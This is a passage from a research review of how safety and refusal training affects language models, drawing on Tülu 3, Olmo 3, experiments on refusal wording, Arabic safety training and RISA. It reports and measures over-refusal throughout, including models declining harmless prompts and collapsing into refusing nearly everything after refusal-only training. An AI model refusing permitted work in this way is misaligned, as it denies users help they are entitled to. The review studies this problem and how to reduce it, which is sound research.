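The Allen Institute for AI then used WildJailbreak in its own releases. Tülu 3, from November 2024, is a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Its supervised training data has about 939,000 prompts, of which 111,000, or 12%, concern safety. Of these, 50,000 come from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from a related set, WildGuardMix, and 11,000 from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline for various reasons, along with similar ones that it should answer.

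Lambert and colleagues score safety as an average over six test sets. Only XSTest and the WildJailbreak test set contain harmless prompts, so the average strongly favours refusing. If the harmful and harmless halves of the WildJailbreak test count equally, a model that refused every message would score about 82 out of 100.

Lambert and colleagues trained one 8B model without any of the safety sets, which lowered its safety average from 93.1 to 74.7. The average of the other eleven benchmark scores fell only from 57.1 to 56.5. They conclude that safety data is largely independent of the rest of the mixture. They also found that contrast prompts like those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal, but gave no figures. They didn't break down the 74.7 by test set, so we can't tell how much of the 18-point drop came from H and how much from B.

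A score of 74.7 is high for a model with no dedicated safety data. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built on the same base model with safety tuning, scored 75.2. Two other open models, tuned from Llama 3 on different instruction data, scored only 43.5 and 47.8. The most likely reason is that Tülu 3's general data also teaches the model to refuse. It includes 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, which must have declined some requests. If so, the 18 points understate what refusals in the training data contribute.

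### Safety scores after each training stage

Tülu 3 and its successor, Olmo 3, both went through supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The same institute trained Olmo 3 from scratch and released it in late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which write out their reasoning first. The table gives the average over the same six test sets, which for most of the Olmo models was calculated from their individual scores. The scoring changed slightly between the two families, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between families.

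| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.9 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The Tülu models' safety scores were highest right after supervised training, and most of the later drop was on disguised requests. The 8B model's refusal rate fell from 88.3% to 62.0% on the disguised requests in DAN, but only from 98.4% to 94.7% on HarmBench. Its accuracy on XSTest, which counts both refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, rose from 90.4% to 93.3%.

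The preference data may have caused part of the loss. To choose the better answer in each pair, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the answers on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness, so a polite refusal could lose to an answer that complied.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give separate results for disguised harmful and harmless requests, from which J can be calculated.

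| Model and stage | Disguised harmful refused | Disguised harmless refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, SFT | 80.9% | 11.9% | 69 points |
| 7B Instruct, DPO | 72.5% | 3.6% | 69 points |
| 7B Instruct, final | 69.1% | 2.0% | 67 points |
| 32B Instruct, SFT | 83.5% | 13.1% | 70 points |
| 32B Instruct, DPO | 51.5% | 0.4% | 51 points |
| 32B Instruct, final | 60.5% | 1.2% | 59 points |
| 32B Think, SFT | 17.6% | 0.8% | 17 points |
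| 32B Think, final (3.0) | 25.6% | 0.3% | 25 points |
| 32B Think, longer training (3.1) | 71.7% | 7.7% | 64 points |

After DPO, the Instruct models refused fewer disguised requests, both harmful and benign. In the 7B model, H and B fell by nearly the same amount, so J stayed the same. In the 32B model, H fell by 32 points and B by about 13, so J fell by about 19. d′ rose in both models, so the 32B model's J fell because its threshold for refusing rose.

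The 32B Think model changed in the opposite direction when its developers extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. Its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests rose from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, and J rose by 39 points. d′ stayed at about 2, so a lower threshold for refusing could explain nearly all of this gain. It is unclear why the threshold moved, because the reinforcement learning prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

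Before that extension, the Think models refused far less than the Instruct models, even though about 4% of the Think models' supervised examples (90,000 prompts) were safety data. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, generated the answers to those prompts. R1 may have complied with some of the harmful ones, in which case the safety data would have trained the Think models to comply as well as to refuse.

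The safety average can be a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. K2-V2 70B Instruct, a competitor in the same tests, refused 99.6% of disguised harmful requests and 94.3% of disguised harmless ones, a J of about five points. Yet its average across the six test sets works out at 88.5, just below the 89.5 of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. It distinguished plain requests fairly well, with an XSTest accuracy of 87.9%.

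Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo with and without safety data, but compared them only on general abilities. Adding safety examples to a small reasoning mixture raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9, mostly through better chat answers, so the safety data did not appear to harm those abilities.

An outside test gives some idea of what the whole process achieved. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B on requests from SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised training lowered the rate to 3.0% for Instruct and 8.9% for Think, and the final models' rates were 3.9% and 7.6%. DPO made both kinds of model less safe on this test but safer in the developers' own HarmBench results.

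Latif and colleagues also tested models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no safety examples in their training. The unsafe rate was 10.3% after training on precise instruction following, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on a general mixture. Depending on the task, training without safety examples can make a model much less harmful or considerably more harmful than its base model. These rates measure unsafe answers, not how often each model refused.

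## Changing how training refusals are worded

Kim and Kim kept the training requests the same and varied only the wording of the refusals, whereas the WildJailbreak experiments varied which examples a model learned from. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when each training refusal had a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. It complied with 71% when they deleted the stock sentence and kept the reason. In both cases, it complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests.

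### Seven versions of the same refusals

Kim and Kim trained four base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3), each on 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and 256 harmful requests from a data set by Bianchi and colleagues. Most of the original answers to those requests already start with a refusal sentence and then explain the refusal. Kim and Kim used a larger chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to put all 256 answers into that form and then write the other versions, changing as little else as possible.

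Some versions keep only the refusal sentence, and others move it to the middle or the end. The last two versions contain only a reason, which either names the requested act or is generic. For a request about counterfeit money, the specific reason begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and the generic one begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

The table shows how often the Llama and Mistral models complied after training on each version. MaliciousInstruct is a set of 100 harmful instructions.

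| Training refusals | Llama, AdvBench | Llama, MaliciousInstruct | Llama, XSTest safe | Mistral, AdvBench | Mistral, MaliciousInstruct | Mistral, XSTest safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 5% | 1% | 56% |
| Sentence in the middle | 3% | 3% | 58% | 3% | 2% | 57% |
| Sentence at the end | 2% | 4% | 60% | 3% | 2% | 60% |
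| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 4% | 6% | 75% |
| Reason only, generic | 3% | 2% | 66% | 4% | 3% | 69% |
| Reason only, names the act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 6% | 8% | 83% |

On AdvBench and XSTest, Llama's J is 37 points when the training refusals contain the sentence and a reason, 69 when they contain only the reason, and 76 when they contain a reason that names the act. For Mistral, the figures are 48, 71 and 77. The order is the same for Gemma and Qwen, and also when OKTest replaces XSTest as the set of harmless prompts.

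Kim and Kim report no run without safety data, so their experiment can't show how much each wording raises H. The closest baseline is from An and colleagues' response-tuning experiment, where the same Llama and Mistral base models refused 39% and 21% of harmful requests without any added refusals, though on different test sets. With each of Kim and Kim's seven wordings, the models refused at least 94% of AdvBench requests. The wording therefore hardly affects how far refusal training closes the gap in H on plain requests, but it greatly affects how many harmless requests the model refuses.

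Training on a small amount of well-worded data can bring a model's J close to that of the developer's release. In the same evaluation, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 7% of AdvBench prompts and 85% of XSTest's safe prompts, a J of 78 points. The model trained on 256 reasons that named the act had a J of 76. For Gemma-2-9B, Google's release had a J of 73 and the experimental model had a J of 70.

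### Better recognition or less readiness to refuse

The published rates can also be used to calculate d′, which shows whether the lower B came from better recognition of harm. Deleting the refusal sentence did make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With both harmful sets pooled and both harmless sets pooled, d′ rose from 1.8 to 2.3 in Llama, from 2.0 to 2.4 in Qwen and from 2.2 to about 2.9 in Gemma.

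Mistral's d′ stayed at about 2.4. The model complied with many more harmless prompts, but it also complied with about 27 of the 620 harmful ones, up from about five. It seems mainly to have become less likely to refuse prompts of both kinds.

Naming the act looks more like a change of threshold in all four models. Specific reasons raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts by 12 to 14 points compared with generic ones, but raised d′ by only 0.1 to 0.2. A developer might still want the change, since J also rose. These estimates are rough because the models complied with so few harmful requests that a handful of answers can change d′ noticeably.

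### When the model never says no

After training on reasons alone, the Llama model answered a question about blowing up a house by calling it highly illegal and dangerous, describing the possible damage and recommending a licensed professional. The answer contained no instructions but also no explicit refusal. Kim and Kim count it as a refusal because it withholds what the user asked for.

Other researchers would label it differently. The judge in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* counts a response as a refusal only if it explicitly declines, so calling something illegal or harmful is not enough. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) follows OR-Bench's rule, which also counts "indirect refusals", answers that offer alternatives without addressing the question. Under the first rule, or with phrase matching, the models trained on reasons alone could have an H close to zero without giving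 out any more harmful information.

Released models usually refuse more openly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted the answers of 16 recent models to 200 harmful prompts and found that the refusals were explicit overall. They call a refusal implicit when the reader has to infer it.

Kim and Kim used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge, with different instructions for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, any attempt to provide the information counts as compliance, even after a disclaimer. The judge was right on 118 of 120 test answers. On harmless prompts, any disclaimer or ethical caution counts as a refusal, even if a full answer follows. One model's answer counted as a refusal under this rule because it apologised for having no body before giving useful tips on shooting a goal in football. Both sets of instructions are strict, so J is lower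 than it would be with most other judges.

To check the second set of instructions, five graduate students labelled 550 answers to harmless prompts. Cohen's kappa between their labels and the judge's was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge labelled the same answers using the more lenient instructions meant for harmful prompts, kappa was only 0.48.

However, all 550 answers came from the Llama model trained on reasons alone, which presumably produces few stock apologies. Models trained with the refusal sentence probably give more answers like the football one, and the students' own instructions did not count a disclaimer as a refusal if the response still gave the answer. Some of the 32-point gap on XSTest may therefore be a difference in style, with the user getting the information either way. Kim and Kim got nearly the same results with GPT-5.1 as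 a second judge, but it followed the same protocol, so its agreement doesn't rule this out.

### How a stock sentence becomes tied to ordinary words

Kim and Kim argue that the refusal sentence teaches the model a shortcut. In training, the same few phrases follow hundreds of harmful requests that share surface wording, such as the word "kill". The model can learn to produce a refusal phrase whenever it sees such a word, without working out the user's intention, and it then refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. A reason for refusing is harder to produce this way because it has to fit the particular request.

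They tested this with five words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. Of the 256 training answers, the roughly 51 to requests containing one chosen word opened with a refusal sentence and then gave reasons, while the rest gave only reasons. They trained a separate model for each word and tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. The table gives Llama's compliance with those prompts, and the last column averages the four models whose refusal sentence was attached to a different word.

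| Word in the harmless prompt | No refusal sentences | Sentence attached to this word | Sentence attached to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

For four of the words, the refusal sentence reduced compliance only when it was attached to that word. The exception was "money": compliance with the "money" prompts fell by 18 points whichever word the sentence was attached to, and by only six more when that word was "money".

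With 50 prompts per word, a single drop of six or ten points is weak evidence, but compliance fell for the chosen word in all 20 comparisons across the four base models. It fell by an average of 17 points on prompts with the chosen word and 6 points on the others. Refusal sentences therefore become tied to particular words, but they also make the model somewhat more likely to refuse in general.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the shortcut can involve more than single words. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed declined 3.6% of these harmless remainders. After training that gave refusals 20% of the weight and ordinary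 answers 80%, it declined 71.4%. When GPT-4o reworded the remainders so loosely that several details disappeared, the rate fell to 45.4%. The model had evidently learned to associate refusal with harmless parts of the requests, although the loosest versions are also vaguer and may sound less suspicious for that reason.

Xue and colleagues then left the refusals as they were, paired the harmless remainders with helpful answers, and added them to the training data. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, a model trained with about 22,000 Alpaca examples had an H of 100% and a B of 96%. With 248 matched examples in place of Alpaca, H was 97% and B was 56%, which raised J from 4 points to 41. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the matched examples, because the Alpaca model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, far worse than anything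 in the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. But the result fits the earlier finding by Li, Yu and colleagues that lookalikes in the training data reduce false refusals.

### Deciding at the first word

Learned associations between particular words and refusals don't fully explain why the refusal sentence does the most damage at the start of an answer. Another of Kim and Kim's tests suggests that any fixed opening reduces compliance with safe prompts. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason in the safety data and left the general examples unchanged, Llama's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a real refusal sentence.

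A phrase of thanks contains no refusal, but in this training data it appears only before explanations of why something is wrong, so a model that has written one is likely to continue with such an explanation. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model thanked the user and then recommended a plumber. Qi and colleagues had similarly found that base models nearly always continue a refusal once they have started one.

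The effect was weaker in other models. In Qwen, training on the thanks lowered compliance by 11 points, while training on the refusal sentence lowered it by 28, so the wording of the refusal also matters.

Kim and Kim also used entropy to measure how certain the models were about the first word fragment of an answer. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option. On XSTest's safe prompts, Llama's average entropy was 0.25 after training with the sentence and 0.84 after training on reasons alone. The model trained with the sentence often put nearly all its probability on one fragment. Low entropy alone doesn't show that this model relied on the wrong words, since training on stock openings would lower entropy in any case.

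Kim and Kim looked for more direct evidence by blanking out one part of a prompt at a time and measuring the change in entropy to see which parts mattered most. They did this for 79 of XSTest's safe prompts. For the model trained on reasons alone, the parts that mattered most were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases. For the model trained with the sentence, they were meaningful parts in only seven cases, risky words in 48 and uninformative words in 24. Kim and Kim sorted these by hand, and deciding what counts as "meaningful" takes some judgement, but the difference is too large for a few debatable cases to explain.

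If the main problem is that models commit to refusing too early, giving reasons first should help, even if the response still ends with a stock refusal. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 15 base models on 200 safety examples and 1,800 examples from Alpaca. For Llama 2 70B, putting a reason written by GPT-4 before each refusal raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 64% to 96%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts stayed at 0%. Reasons written by the base models also helped, but less.

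Kim and Kim's models improved less when the refusal sentence came at the end, reaching only about 60% for both Llama and Mistral. This may be partly because their stricter judge counts any answer containing a refusal sentence as a refusal. The studies also used different base models and differently written reasons.

Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal wording with 15 handwritten alternatives, which raised Llama's compliance with safe prompts from 39% to 55%. Mistral's rose from 49% to 63%, but its compliance with AdvBench prompts also rose, from 1% to 10%. Gemma did not improve on XSTest and complied with 6% of AdvBench prompts.

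Kim and Kim found that asking a model to reason only at test time did little. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts raised the share of safe prompts that the Llama model trained with sentence and reason complied with from 39% to 41%. Si and colleagues had more success with a prompt written to make released chat models reflect on the request first. It raised compliance from 86% to 94% for Llama 3 8B and from 52% to 68% for Google's first Gemma 7B.

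### What the gentler wording costs

On MaliciousInstruct, Llama's compliance rose from 2% with the sentence and reason to 6% with the reason alone and 5% with a reason that names the act. That is three or four more harmful answers out of 100, which could easily be chance. Mistral's compliance rose from 0% to 6% and 8% with the same changes, which is less likely to be chance. The size of the increase also depends on the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, compliance was at most 2% for both models under all of these wordings. Kim and Kim read the harmful answers and found no type of request on which training with reasons alone led to systematically worse results.

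They also ran four harder benchmarks that include disguised requests. Average compliance was as follows:

| Base model | Sentence, then reason | Sentence only | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 27% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 15% | 15% |

Deleting the refusal sentence did no harm on these benchmarks, but deleting the reason made Llama and Mistral more vulnerable. Kim and Kim did not run the benchmarks on the models trained with reasons that name the act, which complied most often with plain harmful requests.

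General ability changed little on average. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen scored lower with reasons alone than with the sentence and reason (69% against 76%), but Gemma scored higher (65% against 59%), so there is no clear pattern.

Refusal rates don't measure how the answers come across to users. Without the apology, a refusal often only states that the request is illegal or unethical. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that such refusals blame the user, who may feel shamed or provoked, especially on sensitive subjects. They analysed the models' wording and did not measure how users reacted. Earlier research they cite found that people dislike brief refusals more than informative ones, so the stock sentence alone isn't obviously kinder. Neither version gives the user any of what they asked for, unlike an answer that helps within safe limits.

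### More data, larger models and no training at all

In Kim and Kim's run with 2,048 safety examples, refusals made up two thirds of the mixture. Llama's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 48% to 16% when it was trained on the refusal sentence alone, but only from 71% to 70% when it was trained on reasons alone. The other base models' compliance fell by 7 to 11 points after training on reasons alone, but it remained well above that of the models trained with refusal sentences.

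The extra data removed much of the excess compliance with harmful requests, although not steadily. Mistral, trained on reasons alone, complied with 6% of MaliciousInstruct requests after 256 examples, 12% after 512 and 4% after 2,048.

Larger models also refused many safe prompts. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 50% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on refusals that combined a stock sentence with a reason, and with 75% after training on reasons alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 42% and 79%. Compliance with harmful requests was at most 3% in all of these runs. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, making it about as long as a stock refusal, Llama still complied with 74% of the safe prompts, so length doesn't explain the advantage of training on reasons alone.

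The wording of refusals matters even without training. Kim and Kim gave the Llama-3.1-8B base model a prompt with general safety instructions and five example exchanges, three of which declined a harmful request. When those three examples gave only reasons for declining, the model complied with 6% of AdvBench's harmful prompts and 81% of XSTest's safe prompts, a J of 75 points. Adding a refusal sentence to each reason lowered these rates to 4% and 52%. On these two test sets, the best prompt made the untuned model almost as selective as the best fine-tuned version.

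## Arabic models: refusal-only data compared with mixed data

A model trained on refusals alone soon refuses almost everything. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tracked this step by step in five models that handle Arabic. They also trained the same models on refusals mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests, which brought H to about 90% or higher in all five.

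### Five models and a test in Arabic

Two of the five models, ALLaM-7B from Saudi Arabia and Fanar-1-9B from Qatar, were built mainly for Arabic. The others are Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. All but Fanar are released chat models that already refused many harmful requests, so the experiment measures what further refusal training adds. Fanar may not be a chat model, because the identifier Zbib and colleagues list for it lacks the "Instruct" label of its chat version.

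The test set is *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025), for which 110 Arabic speakers, mostly from Egypt and Syria, wrote prompts on subjects such as grammar, religion, sport and safety. Two experts labelled a random sample of about 12,000 and agreed 97% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful. Zbib and colleagues used 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. The harmless prompts are mostly everyday questions rather than lookalikes of harmful ones, so a B of 20% is worse for users here than on XSTest.

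For each model, Zbib and colleagues tried several mixtures and selected the run with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90%. J is calculated from their rates.

| Model | H, start | B, start | J, start | Harmless share of mixture | H, after | B, after | J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2% | 19.4% | 67 points | 95% | 92.3% | 16.5% | 76 points |
| Fanar-1-9B | 74.7% | 28.8% | 46 points | 80% | 90.0% | 14.0% | 76 points |
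| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% | 10.6% | 69 points | 95% | 92.8% | 22.0% | 71 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1% | 9.5% | 62 points | 95% | 92.8% | 22.6% | 70 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 8.3% | 62 points | 95% | 92.4% | 18.6% | 74 points |

In ALLaM and Fanar, H rose while B fell. In the other three models both rates rose, and Llama's false refusals doubled while its J rose by less than two points. Llama's d′ went from about 2.1 to 2.2, so its extra refusals came mostly from a lower threshold for refusing. Fanar's d′ nearly doubled, from 1.2 to 2.4.

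The true J values are probably lower. Zbib and colleagues labelled refusals with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, and had people check 300 answers. On that sample, J was 65 points with the classifier's labels and 53 with the human labels. The complement of H also overstates harm, because only 25 of the 44 answers to harmful prompts that people did not count as effective refusals were harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

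### Training on refusals alone

The refusal-only runs used harmful requests translated into Arabic, each paired with a refusal. Each training step used 32 examples.

| Step | Llama, H | Llama, B | Llama, J | Qwen 7B, H | Qwen 7B, B | Qwen 7B, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 10.4% | 70 points | 70.0% | 8.2% | 62 points |
| 5 | 92.7% | 26.5% | 66 points | 74.2% | 9.4% | 65 points |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 92.0% | 18.4% | 74 points |
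| 15 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 98.0% | 38.6% | 59 points |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 99.7% | 65.6% | 34 points |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 99.8% | 85.4% | 14 points |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% | 94.9% | 5 points |

ALLaM and Fanar collapsed as fast as Llama, refusing at least 96% of harmless prompts by step 10. The Qwen models took about 30 steps to pass 80%.

Qwen 7B became more selective before it collapsed. At step 10, after about 320 refusals and no harmless examples, its rates were almost identical to those of the best mixed run. Qwen 3B also matched its best mixed J at step 10. A developer who stopped training then could apparently have done without the harmless data, but the timing would have to be precise, because Qwen 7B's B had doubled by step 15. Its d′ rose from 1.9 to 2.3 in the first ten steps and stayed there until step 20, so the training between steps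 10 and 20 only lowered the threshold.

Early stopping would not have worked for the other three models because their J had already fallen by step 5, to 62 points for ALLaM and 41 for Fanar.

The collapse also occurs outside Arabic. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports refusal-only training of six models on each of five categories of harm, with about 700 examples per run. H reached 93% to 100% in all 30 runs, while B ranged from 18.6% to 99.2% and was below 30% only once. The general examples in the WildJailbreak experiments probably prevented such a collapse on plain requests.

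### What the harmless examples change

Zbib and colleagues also saved checkpoints while training on a mixture of 70% harmless examples and 30% refusals. After 50 steps, each model had seen roughly 480 refusals, as many as in 15 steps of refusal-only training. B was then 35% for Llama, compared with 100% after the same number of refusals alone. For Fanar it was 13% instead of 96%. The harmless examples made much less difference to Qwen 7B (26% instead of 39%) and none to Qwen 3B.

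Longer training on this mixture helped some models but not others. Between steps 50 and 200, ALLaM's B fell from 39.9% to 19.5% while its H fell only from 98.2% to 92.4%, so its J rose from 58 points to 73. Llama's B stayed between 35% and 42%, and its J never returned to its starting value.

In every model except Fanar, raising the harmless share from 70% to 95% lowered B by 10 to 13 points and H by two to four points. Fanar needed more refusals in its training data, because with 95% harmless data its H was only 79.0%. These runs can't isolate the effect of the ratio, since Zbib and colleagues did not equalise the amount of training and have no record of the exact number of examples in each mixture.

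They repeated the selected runs with two other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Four models stayed above the 90% target every time. Fanar met it in two runs out of three, with an average H of 89.95%. Its standard deviation was only 0.41 points, so the mixed result reflects how close its average is to the target rather than unusually large variation between runs.

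The gains carried over poorly to Arabizi, informal Arabic written in Latin letters. On a smaller test set, training raised Qwen 7B's H from 30.0% to 43.3% and Llama's from 83.8% to 88.6%, but Llama also refused 57.1% of the harmless Arabizi prompts. The classifier correctly labeled only 77.5% of audited Arabizi answers. The poor transfer may be because all the harmful training requests were in Modern Standard Arabic, but Zbib and colleagues did not test this by training a model on Arabizi.

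### Adding DPO or a guard

After the mixed training, Zbib and colleagues tried two versions of DPO, each with 10,000 response pairs for harmful requests and 10,000 for harmless ones. In both versions, a refusal was marked as better than a harmful answer. For harmless requests, version 1 used pairs of helpful answers with one marked as better. In version 2, a helpful answer was marked as better than a refusal, which directly penalised false refusals.

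They also tested Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta, before and after the mixed training. The table gives J in points for each combination. The DPO columns use the runs whose data files alternated harmful and harmless pairs.

| Model | Start | Start, guard | Mixed training | Mixed, guard | Mixed, DPO 1 | Mixed, DPO 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 67 | 67 | 76 | 72 | 71 | 72 |
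| Fanar-1-9B | 46 | 77 | 76 | 72 | 67 | 68 (estimate) |
| Llama-3-8B | 69 | 68 | 71 | 71 | 66 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62 | 63 | 70 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 63 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 76 |

Zbib and colleagues estimated Fanar's result rather than measuring it. They took its result with version 1 and added the median difference between the two versions in the other four models, so the estimate provides no independent evidence.

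DPO raised J only in Qwen 7B, by about two points. After DPO, Llama and Fanar refused more requests of every kind, and the other models refused fewer harmful requests. Version 2 was hardly better than version 1 and left Llama's B three points higher. One version 1 run on Llama failed badly, with a B of 74.8% and an H of 89.3%, so DPO can also be fragile.

DPO did much better in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026). A model trained on Hausa examples refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after supervised training and 11.0% after DPO, with H at 100%. That model started with many more false refusals than the Arabic ones, so there was more room for improvement. The source of the refusals may matter too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that preferring human-written refusals inflated the model's refusal rate, whereas preferring refusals the model had written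 itself did not. The report attributes this to the human text being improbable under the model.

Before training, the guard had little effect on four of the five models. The exception was Fanar, whose B fell from 28.8% to 5.4% and whose H rose from 74.7% to 82.2%, giving it a slightly higher J than the mixed training did. The drop in B is puzzling because a guard that only blocks answers can't remove refusals. The setup must have replaced some of Fanar's refusals or changed how the classifier labelled them, and Zbib and colleagues don't explain which. After training, the guard lowered H in every model except Fanar.

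Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Arabic, so a guard model built for the language might do better. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) presents one for Arabic and English, trained on more than 468,000 prompt-response pairs, but Zbib and colleagues did not test it.

### Whether the order of training matters

Zbib and colleagues arranged the same examples in four ways: harmless first, refusals first, alternating or random. The randomly ordered files gave the highest J in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They call this a null result, although *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery*, apparently an earlier version of the study, listed ordering among the things that needed careful tuning. But the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the experiment barely tested the effect of ordering.

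Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, did find a large effect of order. They trained three chat models to refuse unsafe requests and to say "I don't know" when a question went beyond their knowledge. They taught the two behaviors in separate stages, in either order, or mixed both data sets in one run. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. H and B come from XSTest.

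| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | H | B | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 62.9% | 65.5% | 100% | 26.4% | 74 points |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 100% | 15.2% | 85 points |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 25 points |
| Both mixed | 55.4% | 52.3% | 100% | 16.0% | 84 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 69.0% | 62.6% | 99.0% | 35.3% | 64 points |
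| Knowledge, then safety | 70.5% | 70.1% | 100% | 18.2% | 82 points |
| Safety, then knowledge | 61.5% | 60.2% | 100% | 65.8% | 34 points |
| Both mixed | 64.3% | 61.6% | 100% | 22.4% | 78 points |

With safety first and knowledge second, Llama lost 16 points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K, and refused three quarters of XSTest's safe prompts. It also refused more of AdvBench's harmful requests (95%, compared with 69% in the opposite order), but this gain was far too small to make up for the false refusals.

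The choice of data is a simpler explanation for most of the difference in B than Son and colleagues' suggestion that training on safety first broadly suppresses answers. Their safety data came from *FalseReject* (2025), a set of 16,000 harmless queries that look harmful, with answers, built to reduce over-refusal. Llama's B was 12.4% after the safety stage alone and 59.6% after the knowledge stage alone, so in both sequences the final B was close to what the last stage produced alone. Gemma 2 fits this explanation less well, since its B was 79.6% after safety training alone but 32.4% when knowledge training came before it.

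Training a model to say "I don't know" may make it refuse safe requests because the model represents the two kinds of refusal similarly. Son and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each kind and found a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best-matching layer, where 1 means identical directions.

Some of their absolute rates look doubtful. They report that the released Gemma 2 refused more of XSTest's safe prompts than its unsafe ones, while Kim and Kim found it fairly selective. The comparison between orders is more reliable because it uses the same judge throughout.

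The two findings on order are compatible. Zbib and colleagues rearranged examples within a single run, and the software then reshuffled them. Son and colleagues ran complete stages one after another, each with different data and a different aim, so the second stage could overwrite the first. How much it overwrites depends on the stages. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), most safety gains remained after later helpfulness training, but later safety training removed nearly all the helpfulness gains.

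### RISA: correcting answers after the model writes them

RISA, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, does not change the model's weights. The model first generates a response, and a phrase detector classifies it as a refusal or an answer. RISA then scores the request, using fixed rules when the wording is clear and a linear probe otherwise. The probe is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal representation of the prompt. If the score is high and the model has answered, RISA substitutes a standard refusal. If the score is low and the model has refused, RISA prompts it again with added safety guidance. Otherwise RISA keeps the first response, including when the prompt is too unlike the probe's training data.

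Chang and colleagues trained the probe on 1,188 prompts for each of three small chat models. These are the results on XSTest and HarmBench:

| Model | XSTest H | XSTest B | XSTest J | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% → 93% | 12% → 15% | 69 → 78 points | 20% → 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% → 96% | 4% → 14% | 77 → 82 points | 29% → 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% → 93% | 7% → 13% | 71 → 80 points | 6% → 1% |

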